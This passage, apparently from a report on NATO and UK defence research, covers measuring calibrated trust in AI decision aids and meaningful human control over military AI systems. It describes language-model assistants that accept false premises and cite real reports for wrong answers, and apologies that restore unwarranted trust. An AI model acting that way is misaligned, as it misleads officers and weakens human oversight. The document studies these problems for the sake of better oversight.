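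No NATO or allied trial appears to have published measurements comparing staff trust in a language-model assistant with the assistant's accuracy. Judging whether the older results apply to these assistants therefore means comparing the situations.

Some earlier findings on trust in automation probably carry over to AI. People in Muir and Moray's simulated milk plant lost trust in a pump after any sign of trouble, and the German soldiers stopped using the labelling function for a similar reason. Visible errors seem to correct trust in new software as they did in old software. The finding that a convincing explanation can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer should also carry over.

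Findings about how people learn a system's reliability are less certain to apply to language models. In the older experiments, researchers set the error rate in advance and tied the errors to a cause that participants could discover, such as an agent that did not know the commander's intent. A language model's errors can depend on the question itself. In Nitzl and colleagues' example, the search produced an equivalent answer when they reworded the question and spelled the airfield's name differently, but it failed when the question falsely assumed that other nations had taken part in the strike.

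Accepting a false assumption in a question is a problem for an assistant used in a headquarters, because officers under time pressure ask questions full of assumptions. If a major asks why the enemy has left the northern bank when the enemy has not left, the assistant may give reasons and cite real reports for them. It may still answer a neutral question about the same bank correctly, so the major can't learn from this that the tool is bad at questions about bridges or enemy positions.

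The Dutch results matter more with such software because a language model will readily produce apologies and statements of confidence, even if nobody designed them as trust repair strategies. If a model's apologies have no connection with its later accuracy, they could restore trust that its errors had rightly reduced.

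## How can a trial tell justified trust from misplaced trust?

To tell whether trust was justified, researchers need to know which of the software's recommendations were right and what people did with each one. Many trials record only an overall figure, such as an average trust score or the share of advice that people accepted, which doesn't show whether people accepted the good advice and rejected the bad.

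### Two officers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a planning tool gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. An officer who rejects a recommendation works out the answer alone, and sometimes reaches the same answer as the tool. Officers deciding alone are right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the tool's advice was right.

| Officer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions alone | Correct decisions in total |
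|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | none needed | 80 |
| B | 72 | 8 | 14 of 20 | 86 |
| C | 64 | 16 | 14 of 20 | 78 |

Officers B and C both accept 80 recommendations, but B makes eight more correct decisions than C, who does worse than A, the officer who accepts everything. A log of acceptances does not show the difference between B and C, and neither does a trust questionnaire if its scores rise and fall with how often people accept advice.

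B accepts 90 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice. C accepts 80 per cent of each, which is no better than accepting 80 per cent of the advice at random. In Lee and See's terms, both officers look well calibrated, because they accept 80 per cent of the advice from a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time, but only B's trust has any resolution. A trial that checked only whether acceptance matched reliability would pass C and fail A, although A makes more correct decisions than C.

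Rejecting advice improves results only if the officer does better alone on those cases than the software did. B rejected the software's advice in 20 cases and got 14 of them right, while the software got 8 right. The software was right in 16 of the 20 cases where C rejected its advice, so C would have needed at least 17 correct answers to do better.

Assuming that officers are right 70 per cent of the time on every case is generous, since fog over a river bank makes the problem harder for people as well as software. If the officers were right in only half the cases where the software was wrong, B would still be ahead, but by less, with about 84 correct decisions to about 77 for C.

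Civilian research on AI advice has moved towards this way of counting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition in which people must "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and also act on the difference. The requirement to act matters in a headquarters, where a major who is short of time may forward a ranking despite doubting it.

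### Questionnaires and logs

A trust questionnaire takes a few minutes, but its scores can't be compared directly with the software's reliability. Researchers can't tell from a score of 3.6 out of 5 whether an officer puts too much trust in a tool that is right four times in five. They could instead ask officers how many of the next ten recommendations they expect to be right, and compare the answer with the number that are. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures people's views of their own performance in a similar way, subtracting the number of tasks they got right from the number they thought they got right. This is worth measuring too, because officers who overrate their own judgement will reject better advice.

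Even a numerical forecast gives only an average, so B and C might both answer "eight". To tell them apart, researchers would have to stop the officer before each decision and ask how likely the recommendation is to be right. That would interrupt the work they are trying to observe.

The wording and timing of the questions also cause problems. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that existing surveys, written for trust in people or in automation, may miss what is particular to teams that mix the two. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most earlier studies measured trust only once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. The study started from the hypothesis that two biases distort how people adjust their trust over time: outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out, and the contrast effect, judging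 something against whatever came just before it. Outcome bias would raise the major's trust in a tool whose chosen crossing succeeded only by luck.

Logs of accepted and overridden advice record behaviour, which is closer to what a commander cares about. But *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting acceptances does not separate people who follow the advice from people who already agreed with it. In the example, an officer working alone would reach the same right answer as the software in 56 of the 100 cases, so more than half of the accepted recommendations may not have changed the officer's decision.

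Some researchers ask people to answer first, then show them the software's advice and let them answer again. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which people change their answer to match the software's. For numerical answers, the weight of advice measures what fraction of the way they move toward the advice. If a major estimates that a march will take three hours, the tool's estimate is five and the major settles on four, the weight is one half.

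Neither figure shows whether changing was a good idea. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore sorts the cases by who was right at the start. A person with a wrong first answer can accept right advice or stay wrong, and a person with a right first answer can keep it against wrong advice or give way. Two rates follow:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

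relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Low relative AI reliance points to under-trust, and low relative self-reliance points to over-trust. A trial should report both. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, also divides the rate at which people accept right advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. With the acceptance rates in the example, this ratio is 2.25 for B and 1 for both A and C. The ratio is useful but easy to misread. An officer who accepted eight right recommendations and one wrong one, and rejected the other 91, would score 2, almost as high as B, but make only about 72 correct decisions.

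*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also allows for advice that is wrong but less wrong than the person's own answer. Much staff work is like this. If an officer's estimate of a march time is two hours out and the system's is one hour out, the officer does well to accept the system's, though a measure that scores answers only as right or wrong would count this as over-reliance.

Measures that require an officer to answer before seeing the AI's advice have a drawback for military trials. Answering first probably makes the officer less prone to automation bias, as with the Munich pilots who plan before the software checks their plans for faults. Officers in the trial would then be more careful than those who use the tool on a night shift.

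*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way around this problem for studies that did not collect first answers. Researchers count how many people in a group working without the software disagree with its recommendation on each case, which is the most the advice could change. They then count how many fewer disagree in a group that has the software, separately for right and wrong recommendations. Suppose 10 of 20 officers without the tool prefer the southern bridge, against its recommendation, and only 4 of 20 officers with the tool do. The number who disagree is lower by 6 out of a possible 10, so the estimated acceptance rate is 60 per cent. The method does not interrupt officers to ask for a first answer, but it needs a second, equally experienced group, and NATO exercises rarely have a second headquarters available.

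### Time spent checking, and signals from the body

People who doubt a tool check it more, so checking time may reveal distrust that they would not report. *Expérimentation de la confiance d'un utilisateur de système d'IA* (Maille, Amokrane-ferka and colleagues, 2024) describes a French experiment that recorded both checking time and reported trust. The researchers asked 32 students to sort images of the letter O and the digit 0 with the help of a simulated AI. Each session lasted up to three minutes and contained about 100 images, and the AI had already sorted about 80 of them. The AI made no mistakes for some students and got between 10 and 30 per cent wrong for others. The researchers did not tell the students which version they had.

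Students whose AI was unreliable throughout reported less trust in it than those whose AI was reliable throughout, and they spent longer on the pages that showed its work. So they noticed the errors and checked more. The two groups' overall workload ratings did not differ significantly, although students with the unreliable AI felt more pressed for time.

The experiment showed less about whether the students' checking worked. Maille and colleagues counted the mistakes students made on images the AI had left unsorted, and the correct AI answers they changed to wrong ones. Neither count differed significantly between the groups. But the published measures do not include how many of the AI's mistakes the students left uncorrected, which is the usual sign of over-trust. The researchers controlled the AI's errors, so they could easily have counted this.

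The time an officer spends on an assessment is also an ambiguous measure of how carefully they checked it. In a headquarters, a major who has the bridge assessment open for two minutes may be reading it or taking a phone call, and an experienced officer may need only a glance at the date of the data to see that it is stale.

*Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* lists physiological measures alongside behaviour and self-report, and calls the choice among the many available measures overwhelming. Sensors can record heart rate, sweating, brain activity or eye movements continuously, without interrupting anyone, but it is hard to tell what caused a change in the signal. An officer's pulse may rise because they doubt the software or because their soldiers are under fire.

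Eye movements are probably the most useful of these signals, because they can show whether someone looked at specific evidence. An eye tracker could help to detect automation bias by showing that the major never looked at the patrol report about the damaged bridge. It can't show whether a major who did look at the report understood it. None of these signals shows whether the software was right, so they can't identify a mistake in reliance, though they can help to explain one.

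### Trust lags behind performance

People do not revise their trust after every recommendation. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming: Proposition of a New Model of Trust*, compare this delay to hysteresis, the physics term for a system's dependence on its past. A piece of iron, for example, stays partly magnetised after the magnet is gone. In the French model, trust depends on its own history as well as on what the software has just done.

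Each time people use the system, they compare what happened with what they expected. Trust rises when the system meets their expectations and falls when it doesn't, but a single result may change nothing, because the effect accumulates and depends on how much trust there was before. Trust falls more steeply than it recovers. The longer it has stayed high or low, the more contrary experience it takes to change it, a resistance that Unrein and colleagues call inertia. Users can also never return to their starting point, because their first experiences permanently change their expectations.

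A user's expectations of a planning tool may be unsound. If the user expects very little, a bad tool may meet them.

Suppose the brigade's staff have worked for a year with a version of the tool that often used old bridge data, and an update then fixes the fault. The model predicts that they will keep redoing the comparison by hand for some time. If a good tool becomes less reliable instead, perhaps because the brigade moves to terrain unlike any in the tool's data, inertia would keep the staff's trust high when it was no longer justified.

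That second case is over-trust, which the model cannot represent. In the model, trust can approach the level that matches the system's capability but not exceed it. Unrein and colleagues say they will add over-trust in later work. Until they do, the model is better at describing staff who are slow to trust a tool again after it makes mistakes than staff who are slow to notice that it has got worse.

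Unrein and colleagues ran no experiment. Their evidence for inertia is mainly a 2013 study of robots by Munjal Desai and others, in which errors at the start of an interaction changed trust more than errors after long use. For the steeper fall in trust, they cite research suggesting that bad experiences lower trust more than good ones raise it.

Maille and colleagues found partial evidence that trust in an AI falls quickly and recovers slowly. After three sessions, they switched the AI's reliability for half of the students without warning. In the next session, students who moved from an unreliable AI to a reliable one trusted it less than students who had worked with a reliable AI all along. Students who moved from a reliable AI to an unreliable one did not report significantly more trust than those whose AI had been unreliable from the start.

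The evidence is still thin. Each group had only eight students, so the study could easily have missed a real effect in the second comparison. The difference in the first comparison passed the 5 per cent threshold because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the same figures would give a probability of about 8 per cent. The two groups in that comparison also did not differ significantly in how much they wanted the AI retrained, another measure of their opinion of it. The students had spent at most nine minutes with the first AI, which is too short to show much about habits that staff form over months.

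The order of errors in a trial matters as well as their number. If early errors weigh more, researchers will measure less trust when all the errors come in the first hour than when the same errors come in the last, even though the software is equally reliable in both cases. Researchers could measure how long trust takes to adjust by changing the software's reliability halfway through the trial and counting how many recommendations pass before the rates at which participants accept right and wrong advice settle at new levels.

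### Events that force a new plan

The measures so far follow one person through a series of separate recommendations, whereas a brigade staff makes a few connected decisions together. In Dstl's method for team trials, as described by Keirl and colleagues, researchers build the trial around mission-critical events that force the team to adjust its course of action, and score the adjustment.

In the river crossing, such an event might be the loss of the northern bridge at ten past two, an hour before the first tanks arrive. The researchers would decide beforehand what would count as a good response and the latest time it would still help, such as diverting the lead battalion to the southern bridge by half past two. During the run they would record who learned of the loss, when the news reached someone with authority to change the plan, and what the team did.

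Scoring the adjustment avoids some of the difficulty of judging a plan. Experienced officers may disagree about which of three crossings was best, but they will probably agree that sending tanks to a bridge that is no longer there is wrong. The score also covers everyone who handled the information, including a colonel who left the tool's warning off a slide. Finally, it focuses on events that matter, whereas a tally of 100 recommendations counts accepting a wrong marching time as much as accepting a wrong bridge.

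A good adjustment doesn't prove that trust was justified, however. A team that ignored the software all night could respond well to the loss of the bridge, and so could one with an unusually good colonel. To learn about trust, researchers would need some events in which the tool detects the problem and recommends the right change, and others in which it misses the problem or recommends the wrong change but another source gives the team enough information to notice the error. A team that relies on the tool too much would do well only when the tool is right, and a team that distrusts it too much would respond late to events that the tool had handled correctly.

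The drawback is the small number of events. Suppose a trial contains only two wrong recommendations, and B and C accept wrong advice as often as before, 40 and 80 per cent of the time. About one time in three, C would refuse at least as many of them as B by chance alone, so a single run could easily pick the wrong officer. Several teams would have to go through the same events, and the officers who score them should not know which teams had the software.

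The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, takes a similar view of what such trials should measure. In a briefing on testing human-machine teams, it argues that evaluators have to measure the team as well as the person and the machine, and that the team measures should be relevant to the mission, quantitative and objective. Dstl's method is relevant to the mission by design, but it is quantitative and objective only if the researchers fix the scoring rules before the run. Otherwise the score is an expert's impression expressed as a number.

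Measures of trust within a team are at an earlier stage. *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams* argues that research needs new ones as teams grow beyond one person and one machine. Averaging members' trust would not be enough, because a staff in which the major trusts the tool completely and the colonel not at all has the same average as one in which both trust it moderately, but will behave quite differently. *Team Metrics* (van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues, 2024), presented at a NATO symposium in Amsterdam, calls for distributed measures of teaming, coordination and readiness among crews who control several drones. The paper came from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, TNO and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and its abstract reports no results. Other researchers have looked for synchrony in team members' brain or body signals, but its link with performance has depended on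 how they measured it.

### Is distrust a fault?

In a paper presented at the same symposium, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne object to the whole approach. Following the philosopher Karoline Reinhardt, they say that AI guidelines treat a lack of trust as something to overcome. Researchers list factors that raise trust, such as the user's experience or the system's appearance, and organisations then try to optimise them. The user becomes the part of the system that needs adjusting and has no real freedom to refuse.

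They also think these factors measure reliance rather than trust. If trust is placed in the people behind the software, as in their parachute example, a study of one user and one screen leaves it out.

Their alternative is a case study of a particular moment of use. The researcher maps the components, people and beliefs involved, then takes users through the map and asks which parts they trust. For the planning tool, the map might show the patrol that reported on the bridge, the clerk who entered the report, the company that wrote the ranking software and the officer who bought it. A major might say that the ranking is fine but that nobody updates the data at weekends. An acceptance rate would not show that problem, and the remedy would be a duty roster, not a better display. The study was still a plan when Barrett-Taylor and Byrne wrote the paper, and they had yet to develop their interview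 questions or obtain ethical clearance.

Barrett-Taylor and Byrne's argument is an expert judgement, and other British expert judgements lend it some weight. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, judges organisational trust to be the most difficult dimension of trust in AI for command and control, and arguably the most critical. It expects the use of AI in command to remain poor unless military institutions change how they make decisions. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), who studied trust in autonomous systems in the defence and security sector, see a tension between sociology, which treats trust as uncertain and changing, and the sector's demand for formal verification against fixed specifications.

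The experimenters' best reply is that a well-designed trial does not treat distrust as a fault. Officer B rejects twelve wrong recommendations, and each rejection counts in B's favour. The objection is fair against project descriptions that promise more trust and questionnaires whose designers treat a higher score as a success, but it has much less force against a trial that scores responses to right and wrong advice separately. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne themselves accept that performance measures help to show how far users can rely on a tool.

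Interviews also cannot show whether trust was justified. The major may have excellent reasons to trust the clerk, and the clerk may still have entered the wrong bridge that night. Finding out requires a comparison with the facts, which experiments provide. Experimenters can also test how institutions affect trust, as Butcher planned to do by varying a tool's reputation. They could give all the officers identical bridge data, but tell half that it came from their own engineers and half that it came from an ally.

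This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The scores count every refusal of correct advice as a loss unless the officer reaches the right answer alone. But a major may sensibly refuse a sound recommendation because nobody will say who answers for it if it fails, or because the battalions will ask for reasons the major can't give. The log records these refusals as under-reliance. Researchers could distinguish them from refusals based on doubt about the advice itself by asking officers after the run why they rejected each recommendation. A better display might help officers who doubted the answer, but those who doubted the arrangements around it would probably benefit more from a named person responsible for the bridge data than from any change to the screen.

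## Why did NATO's researchers turn from trust to meaningful human control?

A staff officer can judge a system correctly and still have no way to change what it does. Research on trust calibration misses this case because it compares the officer's opinion of the software with its performance. By October 2019, a year after the Southsea symposium, the HFM Panel had an exploratory team working on meaningful human control, asking whether people can still direct an AI-based system and answer for its effects.

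Suppose drone software makes 20 bad proposals during a trial, and each takes effect after a countdown unless the operator objects. Operator D recognises 16 as bad but is too busy to object to 12 of those in time, and so stops only four. Operator E has plenty of time but trusts the software too much, recognises only four as bad and stops all four.

A log of interventions would show the same result for both. But D trusts the software about the right amount and lacks control over it, whereas E has the means of control but trusts the software too much. D needs a longer countdown or fewer drones, and a better explanation of each proposal would not help. E might benefit from seeing the software's record of mistakes. If one of the drones did serious harm, it would be much harder to hold D responsible than E.

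### A term from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A United Nations expert group has discussed such weapons for years. The debate became more urgent in 2021, when a UN report suggested that a drone in Libya's civil war might have chosen its own targets. Jurriaan van Diggelen and his colleagues at TNO cite that case in a summary of their work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and argue that the principle of meaningful human control will have little effect without detailed standards for analysis, design and evaluation.

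The exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, drew its members from Dstl, TNO, NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Swedish and German defence research institutes. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher wrote Dstl's main early paper on the subject. Butcher had earlier designed the experiment on how a tool's reputation affects officers' trust. Boardman and Butcher distinguished control meant to meet legal and ethical obligations, which they called meaningful human control, from control meant to make the system perform well, which they called effective human control.

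Effective control and meaningful control can conflict. If software picked better targets without human intervention, a commander who cared only about results would let it run on its own, but one who also had to answer for the strikes might accept somewhat worse results so that a person could still stop them. Trust calibration can't settle this choice, because it only helps the commander judge how good the software is.

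Boardman and Butcher defined human control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence AI-based systems and lead to the best possible operational outcomes. HFM-330, the NATO task group that followed the exploratory team, dropped the reference to best possible outcomes. In its working description, people influence the system to bring about an effect they want, or to prevent an unwanted effect now or later. This is an improvement because staff can say beforehand which effects they want to prevent, while nobody can tell whether an outcome was the best possible one.

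The exploratory team also divided control into six dimensions. Boardman and McNeish describe these as matters of degree in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The table applies them to the example of the drone that left the northern bridge because its operator was on the radio, with some details added to the example.

| Dimension | The operator's position when the drone proposed to leave |
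|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Could refuse, but could not send another drone instead |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Could stop the drone at the press of a button |
| Time | Had 60 seconds, all of them taken up by the radio call |
| Understanding of the situation | Knew about the vehicles to the west, but not about the engineers near the bridge |
| Understanding of the system | Could see which sensor had found the vehicles, and how certain the software was |
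| Ability to predict the system | Knew that the drone would leave if nobody answered |

The operator did fairly well on most of these dimensions but had no control at the moment that mattered. If researchers scored each dimension from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores, an operator with full marks on five and none for time would get 0.83, a seemingly good result. The lowest score would be a better guide here.

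The last two dimensions overlap with trust calibration. Operator E, who missed 16 bad proposals, probably understood the software poorly, so E's choices were not fully informed and, on a strict reading, E's control was also incomplete. But a user can understand a system well and still misjudge it. A major may know why the planning tool recommends the northern bridge and correctly predict what it will recommend tomorrow, yet overestimate how often its recommendations are sound.

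### Control on paper, and an enemy who knows the rules

Delegates to the UN expert group have also discussed "nominal" human control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, and that person has too little time, understanding or power to affect the result. Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, who absorbs the blame for an accident as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Operator D is a fair example, and researchers who measured only D's trust would not detect the problem.

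NATO's research workshop HFM-322 considered other reasons control can fail. Its June 2023 report covers six themes, including how adversaries might exploit human control. The workshop's conclusions are expert judgements, but a simple example illustrates the problem. If a commander requires a person to approve every engagement and each approval takes 45 seconds, an enemy who launches 20 cheap decoys together creates 15 minutes of work. A real attack at the back of the queue would arrive long before anyone had looked at it. The enemy can also jam the radio link that carries the approvals.

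Taking people out of the decision creates different weaknesses. For example, a decoy could draw away the drone at the bridge. A commander therefore has to ask which weakness the enemy is better able to exploit, and the answer may change during a campaign.

### What HFM-330 produced

HFM-330 worked for about four years. The 15 members whom Boardman and McNeish thank came from seven countries, and several had taken part in the earlier research on teaming and trust. Mark Draper had introduced the report on supervising several vehicles, Chris Miller had proposed displaced transparency, and Axel Schulte led the Munich simulator studies. Their earlier work may be why trust is still part of the group's idea of control. Boardman and McNeish expect a well-designed interface to help users build a mental model of the system and so calibrate their trust in it.

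NATO published the group's report in December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026. The group found broad agreement that human control is necessary but different views on what it involves in practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. In NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, the group starts from three distinctions:

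- When people exercise control. They may do so in real time, as when an operator stops a drone, or beforehand, as when the planning cell writes a policy.
- Who exercises it. One person may hold control, or several may share it, for example the operator, the planning cell and the brigade commander.
- What they act on. Direct control acts on the system itself. Indirect control works through something else, such as an order that keeps drones out of a town.

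These distinctions describe an arrangement more exactly than the usual terms, which place a person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Several officers share prior control of the brigade's drones, and one of them also has some real-time control. Saying that the operator is "on the loop" would leave out the decisive choice, which the cell made the evening before.

The group also treats planning and search algorithms, deep learning, generative AI and distributed AI separately, because people can control each type in different ways. An engineer can read the rules of a route planner. For a deep-learning detector, staff depend mostly on test results. If a language model summarises a hundred reports for the major, the major can correct the summary but can't see what the model left out without reading the reports.

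The report contains 17 approaches to achieving human control, according to GovCon Exec. Three methods from the group and its members show how far this work has progressed: draft system requirements, advance control directives and team design patterns. They apply at different points in a system's life.

### Writing control into a contract

The draft requirements are for the people who buy and test systems. Engineers expect a requirement to be unambiguous and testable, so the group turned each of its six dimensions into sentences like those in a procurement contract. Under the time dimension, the system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, decide and act. Each project replaces the words in square brackets with a number and a test.

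Suppose the drone project allows operators 60 seconds to answer a request, and operators in a trial need 45. The system passes if the trial presents one request at a time. But ten requests an hour keep the operator busy for seven and a half minutes, so if they arrive at random, about one in eight will come in while the operator is still dealing with another. Radio calls take up more of the operator's time. A useful acceptance test would therefore include the rest of the operator's work and require operators to answer a set share of requests, perhaps 95 per cent, in time.

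The requirement on time works well because time can be measured. The system must also provide "[sufficient freedom of choice]", but nobody has a scale for that. Counting options would be a poor measure because a planning tool could offer ten routes to the same bridge. The drafts also rely on the person being "appropriately trained", which leaves part of the difficulty to be solved in training. Boardman and McNeish present the requirements as examples and say that projects would have to do their own analysis.

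The requirements are part of a wider argument that most control happens before anyone uses a system. HFM-330 adopted a cycle that starts with law, policy and organisational culture, then runs through design, testing, training and mission planning to the mission itself and the debriefing afterwards. It repeats when, for example, developers retrain a model or a force moves to a new kind of terrain. In the mined bridge example, the cycle gives an investigator several stages to examine. The designers chose to offer the 60-second countdown, the testers may have tried it only with idle operators, and the planning cell applied it to the most important drone. An investigation limited to the mission would miss these earlier steps and blame the person on the radio.

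### The bowtie

HFM-330's "holistic bowtie" model has the widest scope. It is a map shaped like a bow tie that connects a system of one person and one machine to larger and larger systems, including networks of systems, organisations, societies and the global environment. The top level extends to Earth and space. The model is cybernetic, meaning that it describes control as feedback, in which someone observes an effect, compares it with what they wanted and adjusts.

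In the brigade, the size of the system matters because feedback takes longer to reach the higher levels. The drone operator gets it in seconds and the planning cell by morning. The manufacturer may not hear about the countdown problem for months, and a parliament may need years to change the rules on autonomy. Each level can correct only the problems it learns of, and it may learn of them long after the lower levels needed the correction.

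The map seems useful for checking what a design team has forgotten. It is hard to assess as a theory, because a model that includes everything from one operator to the planet is compatible with almost any outcome. A researcher could test a narrower claim drawn from it, such as that faster feedback from units to manufacturers reduces repeated failures.

Spreading control over so many people is also dangerous, because the designer, tester, trainer, planner and operator can each blame the others when something goes wrong. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions in 2018 that address this. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood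 what the system could do and accepted responsibility for its effects. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, works from these conditions towards a framework that designers of autonomous systems can use.

The tracing condition is hard to meet. For the mined bridge, the chain might lead to the officer who approved the policy. If that officer did not know that silence counted as consent, the condition is not met, even with a signed approval.

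### TNO's patterns and an experiment with medics

Van Diggelen, Karel van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO treat control as a problem of team design. A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide a task. In one pattern the software advises and a person makes every decision. In another the software handles routine cases and passes those that raise a moral question to a person. Designers can compare patterns on paper before they build anything.

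TNO worked through a case with soldiers and robots on a search-and-rescue task, which showed how to apply the method but not whether the resulting teams had more control. The closest thing to a test is *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), an experiment by Jasper van der Waa, van den Bosch, van Diggelen and others. It simulated medical triage using three patterns that gave an artificial agent different amounts of autonomy. Health care professionals worked with the agent under time pressure and with too few resources to follow every medical guideline, so some choices were moral ones.

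The professionals felt in control of the team's moral decisions when they could see the consequences quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences appeared much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, though they later called them useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that time pressure or over-trust explains the limited use.

This exploratory study measured how much control people felt, which may differ from how much they had. Operator E, for example, would probably report feeling fully in control. The finding about delay is still worrying for command systems, because a planning cell learns the consequences of its choices the next night, if at all. If the finding holds for staff officers, they will feel less responsible for an AI-supported plan than a drone operator does for a single flight, and a clearer display would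 not change that.

No comparable study seems to support either the draft requirements or advance control directives. The Munich simulator trials, in which pilots delegated tasks to unmanned aircraft in advance, come closest to evidence on prior control, but they were mainly about guiding the aircraft.

### The Amsterdam symposium

The HFM Panel took up the subject again in October 2024 at HFM-377, a symposium in Amsterdam on human control in information warfare. It drew 180 participants from 28 countries, slightly more than at Southsea. Human control is hard to apply to information warfare because there is often no single moment when a person could give approval. An influence campaign may consist of thousands of messages, each harmless by itself, whose effect builds up over weeks. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* states that control is no longer only a philosophical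 debate and has become essential for interpreting data and coordinating effects.

This brought the discussion closer to ordinary headquarters work. A summary of social media posts affects what the commander does next, even though the officer who approves it has no weapon to abort. The organisers were also more worried about the speed and complexity of modern warfare than about "killer robots", which they listed as a perceived problem. They recommended repeatedly testing AI systems in operational environments and having users, engineers and scientists work together from the start of a project.

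Trust was still a topic at the symposium, where Barrett-Taylor and Byrne gave their paper on trust in the people behind a system. Van Miltenburg and colleagues justified their proposed team measures partly as a way to ensure adequate oversight of drones, when decisions may be made centrally or by units on the spot. These papers argue for new methods and measures. The organisers asked for "robust evaluation metrics" for human control, which suggests that such metrics did not yet exist.

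### Is human control too vague to test?

Critics have said for years that meaningful human control is too ambiguous a concept for law or policy, and several governments have raised this in the UN expert group. Boardman and McNeish list the terms in use, with five adjectives (from "substantive" to "context appropriate") and nine nouns (from "participation" to "agency") that can be combined into 45 phrases. Two governments can mean the same arrangement by different phrases, or disagree about a particular weapon even though they endorse the same phrase.

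One reply is to break meaningful human control into parts. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, proposes five: awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon and its settings to the target), context control, predictability and accountability. The parts affect one another. For example, a weapon becomes more predictable when its commander understands it better or limits where and when it operates. A commander who understands a system poorly could therefore regain some control by restricting it to a small area for a short time. This is more helpful than a general demand for control because it identifies steps a commander can take.

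Breaking a vague idea into parts can leave the parts vague too, as with the requirement for "sufficient freedom of choice". In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025), van Diggelen and colleagues say it is still unclear how to turn meaningful human control into requirements that engineers can implement and verify. This admission is more telling than the same complaint from a government that opposes regulation, because these researchers support the idea.

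Despite this objection, researchers can test whether control is missing, as in the trial with operators D and E. They plant bad proposals, ask operators to mark the ones they think are bad, and count how many the operators stop in time. They could then run the same trial with the stop button disconnected, without telling the operators. If the outcomes hardly change, the button gave the operators only nominal control. Such a trial can't establish how much control is enough to make a strike lawful, which is a legal judgement, but it would give the lawyers evidence to consider.

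### Is it too slow for combat?

van Diggelen (2019), in *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, illustrated the problem with a warship. Small boats are moving towards it. Some are probably fishing boats and one is fast and probably an attack craft, while a slow, low-flying object may be a drone. The crew has too much information, little time and an enemy who wants to mislead them. One side in the debate says that such a battle is too fast for people, and AI must act alone. The other side says that people must control each individual attack, which only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee.

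Most researchers in the NATO groups say that control doesn't have to happen during the battle. Boardman and McNeish name four situations in which real-time supervision may be impossible: the enemy cuts communications, the system must react too fast, there are too many systems to watch, or the system or its information is too complex to understand. They argue that prior or indirect control may then be the only option.

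This is a good answer for the first three situations, since a commander can decide in advance, without time pressure, what a missile defence system may shoot at. It is much weaker for the fourth, because staff who can't understand a system while it operates will also find it hard to foresee what it will do. More time beforehand helps only if testing can reveal how the system will behave.

Kate Devitt, the Australian member of HFM-330, developed the idea of prior control into the advance control directive in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Devitt adapted it from medicine, where patients can set out in an advance care directive which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. A commander would deliberate slowly, with legal advice, and record what an autonomous system may do in circumstances that people can't supervise, such as those that are very fast or so slow that nobody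 could stay attentive. The directive resembles the brigade's drone policy, but its main purpose is to settle responsibility, whereas the policy was meant to save the operator's time.

The medical comparison is limited because a patient decides about their own body, whereas a commander's directive puts at risk soldiers and civilians who had no part in writing it. The staff would also find it difficult to foresee every situation. If an operation produces ten situations that matter and the staff have a 95 per cent chance of foreseeing each one, they will foresee all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most NATO members, also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A system acting under a directive would need to recognise this itself, or someone would have to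 be able to call it back.

Jan Maarten Schraagen, also of TNO, would object to how both sides describe the choice. He argues in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024) that no system has unlimited autonomy, just as no person is perfectly rational, and that there are only degrees of bounded autonomy. On this view, it makes more sense to ask who set the limits and whether they still suit the situation than whether the machine is autonomous. These questions are no easier to answer in a fast battle, but staff can work on them beforehand.

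The speed objection has less force for a planning cell. The brigade has until the next night, and no enemy missile forces the major to accept a ranking within seconds. Any shortage of time comes mostly from how the headquarters chooses to work. If a tool compares three plans in a minute, the commander may expect the briefing an hour earlier, which leaves an hour less for checking. Devitt notes that human factors researchers usually respond to overloaded or inattentive users by changing the interface, reallocating tasks or adapting the user, and seldom by changing the pace of the operation. A commander can control that pace by keeping the briefing at its original time.

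## What do UK and NATO doctrine and policy tell commanders to do?

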